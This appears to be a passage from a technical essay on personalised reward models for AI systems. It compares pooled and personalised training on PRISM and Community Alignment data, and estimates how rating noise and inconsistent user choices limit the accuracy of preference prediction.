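Training on pooled preferences produced three quarters of the gain in ratings. Personalisation added a statistically significant 1.5 points on the 100-point scale. After full conversations, people did not rank either trained model first significantly more often than the other. When choosing between the two models' first answers, people would prefer the personalised model's about 53% of the time.

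Length can't explain the difference between these two models, since their first answers averaged the same 355 characters. But Kirk and colleagues did not give anyone a model with another participant's weights, though doing so would have required no new training. The personalised model also had a different training objective, so even the extra 1.5 points may not come from knowledge of the individual. The two-year delay may have reduced the benefit of personalisation, although 92% of participants agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences.

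When Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on real users, they didn't include responses written for somebody else either.

### How consistently people choose

No reward can predict choices that people would not repeat. Suppose a user picks the first response in a comparison with probability p, and let v = |2p − 1|, which is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a certain choice. Averaged over comparisons, the best possible accuracy is (1 + E[v])/2. If the user's answers are independent, the chance that they make the same choice twice is

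a = (1 + E[v²])/2.

The best possible accuracy therefore lies between a and (1 + √(2a − 1))/2. It equals a if some choices are certain and the rest are coin flips, and it reaches the upper limit if every choice is equally uncertain.

Kirk and colleagues had participants both rate and rank the four models after each set of conversations. The two measures agreed on the favourite 69% of the time, and their rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.57. If ties are rare, a τ of 0.57 means that ratings and rankings put about 79% of pairs in the same order, so the best possible accuracy would be between 79% and 88%. This range is only a rough guide, because participants gave both judgements within minutes, which raises agreement, but the different scales lower it. Participants also judged whole conversations, which probably differ more than two single responses do.

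The ceiling for PRISM itself may be lower. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 683 cases in which a PRISM participant had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many such ratings reflect no real preference, because people have to answer even when they have no opinion.

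A change in a score affects a comparison only if it reverses the order of the two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues put the standard deviation of the change between two ratings at about 15 points. If the errors are normally distributed and independent, a participant would rank two responses in the wrong order 25% of the time when their true scores differ by 10 points, and 2% of the time when they differ by 30. Comparisons from later turns, where scores are closer together, are therefore less reliable than those from opening turns.

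Noise alone could explain a 64% ceiling on PRISM only if people made the same choice when asked again at most 64% of the time. That is well below the 79% in the later experiment, but nobody has directly measured this rate for PRISM comparisons.

### Why personal rewards may fail to help

People may agree about most of the differences between these responses. In PRISM's opening survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with little variation. They disagreed much more about whether an AI should reflect their values (mean 54, standard deviation 26). If most pairs differ mainly in quality, a shared reward will predict nearly everything that can be predicted, even though users differ in other ways.

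The similarity of PRISM's responses makes this explanation more likely for PRISM. It is weaker for Community Alignment, whose responses were meant to express diverse values. But the Community Alignment result comes only from English-speaking annotators, and this restriction may have removed some of the differences between countries.

A shortage of data could also be responsible. Training used 60% of the comparisons, or about 135 for each of the 200 Community Alignment users. By the earlier count, fitting eight directions would then give about 25,400 equations for 32,700 unknowns. Fitting one direction gives 26,800 equations for only 4,100 unknowns, and one direction can already represent two groups with opposite preferences. It did not help either, so a large split of that kind is unlikely unless the embedding fails to capture it.

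Individual preferences might also depend on the topic. Someone may want short answers about programming and long ones about health. A reward with the same weights for every prompt would average these preferences and could miss both. Alternatively, the prompt may already reveal what the user wants, so a pooled reward can adapt to the person without information about their identity. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as a reason pooled training did so well.

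Asking users the same questions more than once could show whether they lack individual preferences or the model fails to capture them. A user with lasting preferences disagrees with themselves less often than with other people. If the two rates are nearly equal, a better model won't find individual preferences in answers to those questions. If users disagree with themselves much less often, but a user's own reward still predicts their choices no better than another user's, the problem is the embedding, the linear reward or the amount of data. The 2,582 sets in Community Alignment that at least ten people judged already show how often different users disagree. Asking some of those annotators the same questions again would show how often they disagree with themselves.
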